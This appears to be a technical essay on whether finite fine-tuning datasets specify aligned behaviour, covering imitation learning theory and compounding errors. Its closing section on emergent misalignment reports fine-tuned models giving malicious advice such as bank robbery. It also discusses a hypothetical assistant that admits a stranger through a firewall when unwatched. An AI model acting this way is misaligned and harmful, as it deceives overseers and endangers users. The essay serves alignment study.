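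Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts like the one about the blocked drain, each answered by one labeller, and that 5% of labellers would give toxic advice on any given prompt. A model that matched the labellers' distribution would give toxic advice 5% of the time on every prompt. The memoriser would give it every time on the roughly 50 prompts whose recorded answer is toxic, and never on the rest, so its average rate across the dataset would also be about 5%.

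Real training moves only part of the way towards memorisation. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Forking*, studied small language models that made repeated passes over the same text. In their idealised account, each pass raises the score of the recorded continuation and lowers all the others, so probability keeps moving away from continuations the model hasn't seen. The effect was strong in models with an added memory for short sequences of tokens, where the share of probability on continuations seen in training rose from 43% to 69% over four passes. But in an ordinary model without this memory, the probability of continuations found only in held-out text rose from 1.3% to 6%. Yu and colleagues warn that the effect is a greater risk in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because developers often repeat small datasets several times. Their tests of this used models with the added memory, so they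 are weaker evidence about ordinary models.

An imitator that copies the records exactly can also miss things that labellers do. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in imitators that developers plan to improve with reinforcement learning. If a useful action is missing from the records, an exact copy never tries it, so later training can't reveal that it works. The paper constructs cases in which no amount of practice with the exact copy makes up for the omission.

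Their remedy starts by adding one to the count of every possible action:

$$\hat\pi(y|x)=\frac{n(x,y)+1}{n(x)+A}$$

Here n(x,y) is the number of times the records pair situation x with action y, n(x) is the number of records for x, and A is the number of possible actions. They then mix this distribution with the exact copy and prove that the mixture has the same performance guarantee as exact copying, up to a constant factor, while giving some probability to everything the labeller does.

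In the drain example, labellers recommend the toxic mixture 5% of the time, so there is a 60% chance that ten labellers' answers don't include it. Suppose seven recommend the plunger and three the snake. A model that copies these answers exactly never recommends the mixture. The adjusted counts give it a probability of 1/13, or 7.7%, and Wagenmaker and colleagues' mixing rule reduces this to about 2.6%. This restores an answer that labellers do sometimes give, but one the designers would rather have lost. Restoring a missing answer is more attractive when it is a rare but correct diagnosis and a reliable scorer will later pick it out.

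Wagenmaker and colleagues tested a version for robots, which adds noise to the recorded movements where the data leave more uncertainty about what the labeller would do. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, it succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 22.2% for ordinary imitation. When they let each robot choose among several sampled actions, using a scorer trained on 2,000 practice runs, the success rates rose to 63.4% for the version with added noise and 36.3% for ordinary imitation.

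The method doesn't determine what a model should do on an unrecorded prompt. With no records, the formula gives every action the same probability, so a model with three possible answers to a new drain question would recommend the toxic mixture a third of the time. For free-form text, A is also far too large for the formula to be useful.

### The verdict under each definition

A finite dataset can be outer aligned if we judge only its recorded examples, and someone can check this by reading them. But as Ngo objected, a model that only memorised those examples would also pass, so passing is no evidence of how a model would respond to the firewall prompt.

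Hubinger replied that the model must also be optimal on every input it receives in deployment, which excludes a memoriser that mishandles a new prompt. Another participant in the discussion objected that a model receives only finitely many prompts in its lifetime, so a table of answers to all of them would also score perfectly, yet it seems odd to call a table intent aligned. This is fairly harmless, since a table that gives a good labeller's answer to every prompt it receives does no damage. A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows which prompts the table must contain until deployment ends.

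If we judge the training distribution, whether it is outer aligned depends on the process that produced the examples. The dataset is evidence about that process, but it can't prove that the process never produces unwanted answers. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 randomly chosen examples and finds nothing wrong. The reviewer can be 95% confident that the rate of unwanted answers is below about 0.3%. A perfect imitator answering a million prompts a day could still give up to about 3,000 unwanted answers daily.

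If outer alignment must hold on every input the model meets in deployment, then by the firewall argument a chat assistant's dataset is not outer aligned, unless something other than the examples determines the answers the dataset lacks. Researchers have proposed several candidates.

### Asking what the labellers would have said

Hubinger treats the labelling process as the objective and the dataset as a sample of its output. The optimal model must then answer the firewall prompt as the labellers would have. If they would have updated the firewall properly, the model that lets in a stranger is no longer optimal, and the objective can be outer aligned.

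But "would have" is incomplete, because feedback on situations outside training is undefined until someone chooses a specific counterfactual, as Shah points out in *Pop quiz*. The counterfactual must specify whether the labeller has five minutes or an afternoon, whether they can see the network's logs, and which written instructions they follow. For example, OpenAI's instructions for training data and for the final evaluation could define opposite targets on a harmful request.

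Some prompts have no reasonable counterfactual. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* acknowledges that a process for providing rewards may be totally inapplicable to novel circumstances, and sets the problem aside. A labelling process can fail in the same way. If the prompt is six hours of output from a machine that didn't exist when the labellers were working, they might have written nothing, as InstructGPT's contractors did with unclear prompts.

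A more basic objection is that answers the labellers never gave had no effect on the model. Suppose two companies hire different labellers, who happen to write identical datasets. The companies use the same code and random seed, so their models are identical. One team would have handled the firewall prompt properly, while the other would have let the stranger in. If the labelling process is the objective, the first company's objective may be outer aligned and the second's is not, even though their models behave the same way.

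Ngo similarly argues in *Outer vs inner misalignment* that a model's behaviour in a test depends on the rewards it received in training and how it generalises from them, regardless of the score the original reward function would assign to the test case. Shah adds that correcting the feedback process therefore leaves the model unchanged if the feedback would have been wrong only on inputs that training never included.

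*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) relies on the same point in a proof about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where knowing one answer tells you nothing about another. Training can't depend on the answers to unseen questions, so the proof can treat those answers as if they were chosen at random after training.

One commenter on *Pop quiz* replied that developers often do know what feedback they would have given, because they can ask the labellers. Asking them is a good idea, but once a developer adds the new answer to the training set, that answer is no longer hypothetical, and the larger dataset is still finite. The labelling process is therefore worth judging when a developer decides which labellers to hire, how to instruct them and what else to ask them, but it doesn't determine how a model already trained on their past answers will behave.

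### Human generalisation, priors and possible histories

Finnveden discussed a similar gap in ordinary pretraining text, which covers a tiny part of what a user might type. He listed several ways to define the right answers for inputs it doesn't cover.

The most intuitive option on Finnveden's list is to ask how people would generalise. The correct continuation is whatever people would predict if they became very good at predicting the training text. People who had studied the 10,000 answers about office networks would be very unlikely to conclude that an unwatched assistant should admit strangers. One commenter thought this option was the only feasible one, because people could notice when a prediction was about to become self-fulfilling and refuse to take part.

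It works less well when people draw different lessons from the same examples. After reading fifty refusals to give instructions for making weapons, one person might expect the assistant to refuse any question about weapons, while another might expect it to answer historical questions about them. And if labellers regularly praise weak essays, a skilled predictor will expect them to praise the next weak essay, even if a more generous interpreter would treat the praise as a mistake.

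Another option is a universal prior, which gives more weight to shorter computer programs and which Hubinger worried might be malign. Conditioning it on the dataset gives a probability for every answer to every prompt, but these probabilities depend on the programming language used to measure program length.

Even a benign prior gives some probability to bad exceptions. Suppose "answer as a careful network engineer would" fits all the data, and adding "except when nobody is watching" takes another 20 bits. If each extra bit halves a program's weight, the version with the exception has about a millionth of the weight of the plain one. But there could be up to a million exceptions of that length, and their combined weight could equal that of the plain rule. Most of them might be harmless, but the prior doesn't guarantee that.

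Finnveden's most elaborate option uses quantum randomness to define the right answers. History could have gone many ways since some past moment, such as the beginning of the internet. In some of those histories, researchers trained the same kind of model on the same data. The right answers are those in the test sets they held back, weighted by the probability of each history. Finnveden saw that this would cause trouble for some prompts. A question that comes with the factors of a famous, very large number would hardly ever appear in such a test set, so it would pick out some very strange histories.

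For a fine-tuning dataset, this would give the answers that labellers wrote in other histories. Nobody can calculate those answers, and there would be no reason to expect them to be better than the ones labellers wrote in our history.

### Preferring the simplest model

Developers could change the objective to break ties, for example by adding a complexity penalty to the sample loss. The model that betrays its designers only on the firewall prompt would then score worse than the model without that exception, because the exception adds complexity without reducing the loss. This answers the argument from ties for arbitrary exceptions.

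However, the simplest model that fits the data may not be the one the designers want. If every patient in a medical dataset is an adult, "give the standard dose" is simpler than a rule that adjusts for children. A penalty on description length can even make the model ignore some examples. Suppose the rule for children takes 20 bits to describe, or 13.9 nats, and reduces the loss by 5 nats on each example involving a child. If the objective adds the description length to the total loss, two such examples save only 10 nats, so the optimal model drops the rule and gives children the adult dose. Three examples save 15 nats, so the optimal model keeps the rule.

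| Examples involving a child | Loss saved by the rule | Cost of describing the rule | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 nats | 13.9 nats | Gives children the adult dose |
| 2 | 10 nats | 13.9 nats | Gives children the adult dose |
| 3 | 15 nats | 13.9 nats | Adjusts the dose |

Such a penalty tends to remove a rare safety rule. Developers can counter this by adding more examples of the rule or giving them more weight, but only if they know the rule matters.

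Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use a penalty of this kind, but neural networks have what Ngo calls inductive biases, which may favour simple solutions in some sense. These biases come from the network's design, its pretraining and the details of training. Someone who relies on them to choose between solutions that fit the dataset equally well is judging all of these along with the dataset, and most of the evidence has to come from trained models.

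### Estimating how much the dataset misses

A more modest claim is that a model will probably do what the designers want on the next prompt. To support it, a developer needs to know how likely the next prompt is to be of a kind the dataset doesn't contain. The developer can estimate this from the dataset, as long as the mix of prompts stays the same.

Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 examples by type of prompt, and 1,200 of them are the only example of their type. If we pick one example at random, there is a 12% chance that none of the other 9,999 share its type. The next prompt to arrive is in almost the same position relative to the full 10,000, so it has about a 12% chance of being a new type. This is called the Good–Turing estimate.

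*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a bound on the error. If M is the true chance of a new type and G is the estimate, then with probability at least 1 − γ,

$$|M-G|\le \frac{1}{N}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}.$$

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is about five percentage points, so the true chance is between roughly 7% and 17%. The bound assumes that examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Groups of examples built from a single instruction, as in InstructGPT's dataset, break this assumption and can make a type look common when only one person thought of it.

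The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses the same method to track new items, notes that grouping them by wording counts paraphrases as different types and so overstates novelty. If merging paraphrases reduced the 1,200 singletons to 300, the estimate would fall to 3%. But merging too much hides real gaps. A developer who puts all questions about doses into one type will conclude that the dataset covers doses for children when it contains only questions about adults.

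The 12% is the share of prompts without a precedent in the dataset, which can be very different from the share the model gets wrong. The model may answer every new prompt correctly if the answers follow a pattern, as in arithmetic, but it can only guess if they are arbitrary facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that, with enough data, a well-calibrated model's error rate on such facts cannot be much lower than the share of singletons among the examples, provided each question has many possible wrong answers.

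Rajaraman and colleagues use the same quantity to bound how far an imitator can fall short of its labeller. In their analysis, the expected shortfall comes only from attempts that reach a situation absent from the dataset. They also prove that no method can avoid such losses in the worst case, because the imitator has no information about what the labeller does in those situations. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) gives the same explanation for the limits of learning from fixed recordings.

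For single answers, we can bound the chance that the next prompt is of a type missing from the dataset. If a type has probability p, the chance that it is missing from N examples and then appears in the next prompt is p(1 − p)ᴺ. This is largest when p is about 1/N, where it is about 1/(eN). With 5,000 types and 10,000 examples, the expected chance that the next prompt is of a missing type is therefore at most about 5,000/(10,000e), or 18%. Doubling the number of examples halves this bound.

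### Prompts that are rarer in training, or absent

Once users send a different mix of prompts than the dataset contains, the Good–Turing estimate no longer describes deployment. If the types missing from the dataset become five times as common relative to the others, the chance that the next prompt is of a missing type rises from 12% to about 41%. We can't estimate that factor of five from the dataset. A change of this size is realistic, since sensitive prompts were more than seven times as common in InstructGPT's mostly customer-written comparison set as in its fine-tuning set.

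More data of the same kind will eventually include the rare types, but this can take a long time. A type that makes up one prompt in 100,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from 10,000 examples. An assistant that receives a million prompts a day, in the same proportions, would get about ten of that type daily. Sampling prompts from deployment logs finds the rare types faster when they have become more common in use.

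Other prompts have no chance of entering the dataset. Curators may have deleted them, labellers may have skipped them, or they may concern tools that didn't exist when the data was collected. Good–Turing estimation doesn't cover these prompts, because it estimates only what the same process would produce next. If the collection process never produces prompts about children, the estimate could fall to zero even though the dataset has none.

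| Kind of prompt | Does the dataset determine the optimal answer? | Would unlimited data from the same process? | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the dataset | Yes | Yes | Read and correct the recorded answers |
| Unrecorded, equally common in collection and in use | No | Yes | Collect more, and use Good–Turing to estimate what is missing |
| Unrecorded, rarer in collection than in use | No | Yes, but perhaps only after a very long time | Take prompts from deployment logs |
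| Impossible under the collection process | No | No | Change how prompts are collected |

### Settling for "probably aligned"

A claim of probable alignment can be reasonable for a low-risk product, but an average over prompts doesn't show how serious the failures are. If a recipe assistant does what its designers want on 99.9% of prompts, the failures may spoil a few dinners. The same rate would be alarming for an assistant that controls firewalls, because one act of sabotage could matter more than the other 999 answers.

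The probability also holds only if nobody is looking for failures. Someone who wants the model to misbehave can try thousands of prompts and then reuse the one that works. If the weak spots are in subjects that the curators removed, an attacker who guesses this will find them sooner. A failure rate measured on ordinary users' prompts is therefore a poor guide to an attacker's chances of success.

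The argument from ties shows only that bad optimal models exist, so training may still be likely to find a good one. A developer may care more about this likelihood than about Hubinger's definition. Every tied model has the same loss, so the developer has to estimate the likelihood from how real models generalise.

Developers can also shrink the set of prompts on which the model acts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system can be safe on every input if "I don't know" is always an acceptable answer. Its safety outside the list comes from a rule the designers wrote, not from the examples.

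The rule is easy to apply when a question must match the list word for word. But a useful assistant also has to accept paraphrases, so something must decide whether a new prompt is close enough to a recorded one. If another trained model does this, the argument from ties applies to it too. That model could approve every familiar question in its training data and still let through the request to change the firewall while nobody is watching.

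## Long tasks: errors in copying and errors in the examples

Users supply some of the prompts that a dataset lacks. In a long task the model also creates many itself, because each of its outputs becomes part of its next input.

For example, an assistant trained on recordings of careful bookkeepers might be closing a company's monthly accounts in 100 steps when, at step 12, it enters a $1,500 invoice as $15,000. The books are now wrong by $13,500. The bookkeepers never made this mistake, so no recording contains such books, and the training loss doesn't constrain what the model does next. It might find the error, or it might invent an entry to make the totals balance, which would take it even further from the recordings. The same thing can happen within a single answer, where one wrong token changes the text the model uses to predict the rest.

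Fine-tuning doesn't test for this, because during training the model never continues from its own output.

### How a small error grows

Standard supervised learning assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that imitation violates this assumption, because the model's actions influence its later inputs. They proved that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

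The argument is short. Let ε be the chance that the model makes a mistake at a given step, measured in situations the labeller reached, and let H be the number of steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the model somewhere unfamiliar and spoils every step from then on. A first mistake at step h spoils H − h + 1 steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-h+1)=\frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}\le \varepsilon H^2.$$

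With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the sum is about 5 steps and the simpler bound εH² is 10. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected number of spoiled steps would be 0.1, so the knock-on effects can increase it about fiftyfold. In a 1,000-step task with the same ε, the first mistake would spoil about 368 steps on average.

This is an upper limit, because a mistake does less harm if the model can recover from it. A bookkeeping model that notices a wrong total and fixes it two steps later loses very little. But recordings of people who rarely make mistakes contain few examples of recovery.

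### DAgger: labelling the situations the model reaches

One remedy is to collect labels for the situations the model gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, called their version DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works in rounds:

1. Train a first model on the labeller's own recordings.
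2. Let the model do the task, and save the situations it reaches. In early rounds the labeller may take some of the steps.
3. Ask the labeller what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat.

At the end, the developer keeps the model that does best on a validation test. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) says the main advantage is that the model learns to recover from its past mistakes. The bookkeeper would now see the books with the $13,500 error and show how to correct them.

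If the labeller can always correct a mistake within three steps, and the model learns to do the same, each mistake wastes at most three steps. With a mistake rate of 0.001 per step in the situations the model itself reaches, the expected number of wasted steps is at most 0.3 over 100 steps and at most 3 over 1,000. This number grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square. But labelling later steps can't fix an irreversible mistake, such as sending a payment that nobody can recall.

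Retraining on all the data isn't essential. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the same kind of guarantee holds for any "no-regret" learning method, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human labeller, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the labeller. DAgger outperformed earlier approaches on both.

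DAgger changes the dataset as well as the training method. The prompts depend on which mistakes a particular model makes, so the finished dataset may suit that model better than a later one. The labeller must also stay available and give sensible answers in bad situations that they would never have created themselves.

### When plain imitation is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the number of recordings needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task if the model is trained with the usual logarithmic loss and the labeller is realisable, meaning the model can copy it exactly. The quadratic bound, for years the standard argument against learning long tasks from fixed recordings, is therefore too pessimistic about ordinary fine-tuning.

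A simplified case shows why. Suppose the labeller always does the same thing in the same situation, and the model must choose among 2⁵⁰ fixed policies, one of which is the labeller's. A policy that departs from the labeller at some point in at least 10% of tasks has at most a 0.9⁴⁰⁰ chance, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, of agreeing with 400 complete recordings. Even with 2⁵⁰ such policies, the chance that any of them agrees with all the recordings is below one in a thousand. This bound doesn't depend on the number of steps in each task.

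The classical bound is still correct, but it takes the error per step as given. In this example, 400 recordings limit the chance of departing anywhere in the task to 10%. That is about 0.1% per step for a 100-step task and 0.01% for a 1,000-step task, so the error per step falls as tasks get longer.

More generally, for a labeller who always acts the same way, the shortfall in the model's expected score is at most of the order of

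$$R\,\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where R is the highest possible score for a whole task, |Π| is the number of policies the model could learn, n is the number of recordings and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. When labellers vary, the fraction goes under a square root, so halving the bound takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. The logarithmic loss works here because adding it up over the tokens gives the negative log-probability of the entire recording. Minimising it therefore fits whole tasks and not just isolated steps.

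The result depends on several conditions besides realisability:

- Training must find a model with the lowest sample loss.
- The model must reuse the same policy at every step, as language models do with their parameters. If it learned a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| would grow in proportion to H, and so would the number of recordings needed.
- The score for a whole task must have a limit that doesn't depend on its length, as when an answer is simply right or wrong. If every step earned a point, R would equal H.
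- The theorem counts complete recordings, so 400 recordings of 1,000 steps still take ten times as much work as 400 recordings of 100 steps.

Under these conditions, even a method that can question the labeller during training does no better in the worst case. Yet developers often find that interactive methods such as on-policy distillation, which trains a model on its own answers, beat plain fine-tuning. One possible reason is that real labellers often aren't realisable, as seems to be the case when a small language model is trained on a stronger one's answers.

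In May 2026 Xu and colleagues analysed that case, measuring error by the KL divergence of the model from the labeller over a whole task. They split the error into a part that exists because no available model matches the labeller and a part that exists because the data are limited. The first part is at most slightly more than the divergence of the best available model, however long the task. They also prove that no method can in general stop the second part from growing with the task's length. More recordings reduce only the second part.

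Xu and colleagues contrast this with work by Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), who measured error by squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, with a maximum of 1. By that measure, any computationally practical method may multiply the best available model's error by a factor proportional to H. Xu and colleagues therefore attribute this amplification to the choice of measure.

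That is mathematically sound, but measuring a model differently doesn't improve its behaviour, and the best available model's divergence usually grows with the length of the task too. If that divergence is 0.001 nats per step, it totals 0.1 nats over 100 steps and 1 nat over 1,000. For scores between 0 and 1, the labeller's expected score and the model's differ by at most the square root of half the divergence. That is about 0.22 for 100 steps and 0.71 for 1,000, and a bound of 0.71 guarantees very little. The analysis also assumes a limit on how many times more probable a step can be for the labeller than for the model, so it doesn't cover cases like the block-stacking robot that could never work as fast as the person.

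### Labellers who slip

So far the standard has been what the labeller does, but designers usually want what the labeller would do without slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) studies this problem with a labeller who takes the intended step with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes a step drawn from some other distribution, ν. A slip also changes what the labeller sees next, and so affects later steps in the recording. The model has to match the error-free labeller using only the flawed recordings.

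They prove that the number of recordings needed can grow like (1 − η)⁻ᴴ. This holds for every method that learns from a fixed dataset, even if it knows η and ν exactly. The table shows how large that factor is.

| Steps in the task | Slips in 0.1% of steps | Slips in 2% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | about 600 million |

The factor stays small as long as the labeller makes no more than about one slip per task, and it explodes beyond that.

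Their proof uses a task in which no error can be recovered from. A bookkeeping equivalent would be software that locks the books after any wrong entry, so that the rest of the recording is always the same call to technical support. Suppose two candidate policies agree on everything except the last of 1,000 steps, where one pays the tax bill from the current account and the other from the pension fund. An error-free bookkeeper would always reach that step, but one who makes an error on 2% of steps reaches it in only about one recording in 580 million. The other recordings can't be used to tell the two policies apart.

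Careful curation wouldn't help here. Keeping only the flawless examples would provide an excellent target but would mean discarding nearly all the recordings. Correcting the first wrong entry by hand wouldn't supply the steps the bookkeeper would have taken after a correct one.

The theorem describes the worst case, and in most work an error does less damage. People complete tasks of 1,000 steps largely because they notice and undo most of their mistakes, so the later steps in their recordings are still useful. The theorem is more worrying for written reasoning, where an early error in a calculation can make everything after it worthless as an example.

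### Asking the same labeller at each step

Sriraman and colleagues also prove that the exponential growth disappears if the model performs the task while the same unreliable labeller says what to do at each step. The labeller's answers become training data, but the model's own actions determine the next situation, so a labeller's mistake spoils one label without affecting later steps.

In the bookkeeping example, a model that has learned the first 999 steps asks which account to use at the last one. In the proof, an error at this step is equally likely to pick either account, so the reply is right 99% of the time. A few such questions are enough to settle which account to use, while hundreds of millions of recordings might not be.

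The NAIL algorithm needs a number of rounds that grows at most with H², where H is the number of steps in the task. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 therefore multiplies the requirement by up to 100. For a fixed dataset with slips in 2% of steps, the same change multiplies the requirement by about 79 million in the worst case.

These guarantees assume that the developer knows how often and in what way the labeller slips. Without that knowledge, there may be no way to tell what the labeller intended. Sriraman and colleagues give a second algorithm for this case, but it requires the labeller to have a single intended action in each situation. Let ρ be the largest share of slips that any one action can account for. The intended action then appears at least 1 − η of the time, and any other at most ηρ, so the intended action is the most common whenever η(1 + ρ) < 1. If 30% of steps are slips and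 no single action makes up more than half of them, the intended action appears at least 70% of the time and any other at most 15%. Like majority voting through greedy decoding, the method fails if the labeller makes the same mistake most of the time.

### Two experiments with unreliable labellers

The first experiment used a deliberately simple task in which a small model had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 7) and write down each running total. The labeller was a trained model that almost never made an error. To make it unreliable, the researchers gave its output at each step a 20% chance of being replaced by a random digit from 0 to 6. After the labeller's first wrong total, all its later totals were random.

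Only about 0.3% of the 3 million recorded examples used, or roughly 8,800, were free of errors. The model learned essentially nothing from ordinary fine-tuning on the full set. Standard on-policy distillation also failed, but the two methods based on NAIL reached perfect accuracy.

The NAIL methods use greedy decoding when the model does the task, whereas standard on-policy distillation samples the model's steps. This matters because the labeller's feedback became random as soon as the model's working contained a mistake. Sampling introduces random mistakes, so the model soon stops getting useful feedback. With greedy decoding, a model that has learned the first few totals gets them right every time and can go on to learn the next. A little randomness in the model's steps did no serious harm, but more of it hurt both NAIL methods.

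With an error-free labeller, ordinary fine-tuning learned fastest, as Foster, Block and Misra's theorem would suggest. One form of on-policy distillation stayed close to chance even then, because of the model's own sampling errors. In some intermediate settings, a small amount of noise in the recordings helped ordinary fine-tuning. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the noise helped by exposing the model to situations outside the labeller's usual path.

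This task closely resembles the theorem's worst case, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how often it does. The second experiment was more natural and used school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The labeller was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, and the model it taught had 270 million. At a temperature of 1, the labeller solved about 60% of the test problems. To make it unreliable, the researchers raised the temperature to 4. It then solved none of the problems and often produced strings of random characters.

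With the reliable labeller, all the interactive methods clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning, and the best reached about 40%. The labeller was nearly four times the model's size, so part of this advantage may exist because the model couldn't match the labeller. With the unreliable labeller, ordinary fine-tuning and standard on-policy distillation both scored 0%, although the model had solved 9% before any training. At least one NAIL method improved on that 9%. The main text reports this improvement only for the version that minimises KL(model‖labeller), while the appendix reports that both versions succeeded.

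A labeller at a temperature of 4 is also unreliable in an unusual way. Raising the temperature flattens its probabilities but keeps their order, so the right token is still the most probable wherever it was before. But someone who sincerely believes a wrong method ranks the wrong step first, so asking them again at every step wouldn't help.

### What remains at the exact optimum

Compounding error comes from imitating the target imperfectly, not from the target itself. At the population optimum, the model reaches each situation exactly as often as the labellers did, so it drifts no further than they did, provided that the software and people it deals with respond as they did during recording. DAgger is useful because real models fall short of this optimum.

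The training target includes the labellers' mistakes. A model that perfectly imitated a bookkeeper who makes mistakes in 2% of steps would make them at the same rate, and would complete 100 steps without one only 13% of the time. Hubinger's definition allows such mistakes as long as the bookkeeper was trying to help, so the objective could count as outer aligned even if the model hardly ever finished a long task correctly.

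A developer who knows how the labeller slips can correct the target by changing the loss. Sriraman and colleagues assume that the recorded step is a mixture of what the model would do and the known noise:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\Big[(1-\eta)\,\pi(a_{ih}\mid s_{ih})+\eta\,\nu(a_{ih}\mid s_{ih})\Big]$$

Here s is the situation and a is the recorded action at step h of recording i. With unlimited data, the error-free labeller minimises this loss. The objective is therefore right, but because of the exponential data requirement, there may be no realistic dataset large enough to reach its optimum. Someone who judged the objective only by its optimum would miss this problem.

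Curators can also make the examples better but harder for a model to imitate. If they delete every slip along with the steps that repaired it, a perfect imitator would never slip, but a real model sometimes will, and its training data will contain no examples of how to recover. It is often better to keep both the slip and the repair in the data and exclude only the slip from the loss, so that the model sees the slip but learns only to correct it. If the recordings contain too few slips, developers can create more. Sriraman and colleagues mention one method, DART, which adds noise to the labeller's actions so that the recordings include recoveries.

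## How trained models extend curated examples to new situations

Even recordings that include mistakes and repairs cover only some of the situations a model will meet. Many possible models achieve the same lowest loss on the recordings but can behave differently in other situations, and we need experiments to find out which of them training tends to produce. In some experiments, a narrow dataset changed a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, while in others, thousands of good examples did little to improve its behaviour on very similar problems.

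### Insecure code, with and without a reason

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

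The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), this removed most of the effect. A program that scanned only the answers for security holes would have rated both datasets the same. What a model learns therefore depends on the requests as well as the answers, so a curator has to judge each answer together with its request.

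The user's request matters because the examples are evidence about what sort of assistant would write them. Suppose a model's predictions start from odds of a million to one that the assistant is careful rather than hostile. Suppose also that a careful assistant leaves a security hole in its code 1% of the time and a hostile one 50% of the time. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of hostility by 50, so four of them make a hostile assistant the more likely explanation. But if the user asked for insecure code, and both kinds of assistant would supply it equally often, the odds stay the same even after 6,000 examples.

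This calculation omits a third assistant, which is hostile about code and helpful about everything else. That assistant fits the insecure examples just as well as the hostile one, so the dataset alone can't explain why the misalignment spread. Part of the explanation must be what the model had learned before.

Later studies found a less clear difference between the teaching version and the plain insecure version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a 2025 study by Dickson in which the teaching version made open-weight models significantly more misaligned than they were before fine-tuning, though less so than the plain insecure version did. Dickson's misalignment rates were well below 1%, so the absolute differences were small. The citing paper's own tests did not clearly show which version caused more misalignment.

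No designer wants an assistant to hide security holes, so the insecure dataset fails even the narrowest of the three readings. In emergent misalignment, bad examples do more damage than their subject would suggest, so it isn't evidence that good examples produce bad models.

### Bad advice about cars and health

Wang and colleagues checked whether the effect occurred only with code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

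In every subject, training on the wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and training on the correct ones didn't. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the grader classed as incoherent. Still, curators are most likely to miss subtle errors.

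Wang and colleagues also found broad misalignment when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer. They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

They looked for that representation with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. They searched its 2.1 million features for those that became more active after training on wrong answers and also changed the model's behaviour when adjusted directly. The most influential one normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in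 the misaligned models suppressed them. On this account, pretraining teaches a model many characters, and fine-tuning strengthens whichever ones make the recorded answers more likely. Training on bad advice about brakes would then strengthen characters who give such advice deliberately, and who also tend to behave badly elsewhere.

Mixing good answers in with the bad ones reduced misalignment. With the dataset fixed at 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the code answers were insecure, or once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong. But the toxic persona feature was already more active with only 5% bad answers. At that level the models still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 prompts, so a developer who relied on those prompts would have missed the change.

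The misalignment was also easy to suppress. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1%, and training it on 120 correct health answers cut the score to 0.5%. The model retrained on health answers remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This suggests that the health examples stopped the misalignment from extending to other situations without fully removing the model's tendency to write insecure code.

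### Some models barely change

Emergent misalignment doesn't appear in every model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, only two of 12 open-weight models were significantly less aligned after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code under both random seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two affected models, were among the three largest tested. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was less aligned after training on insecure code than on secure code with one seed, but more aligned with the other.

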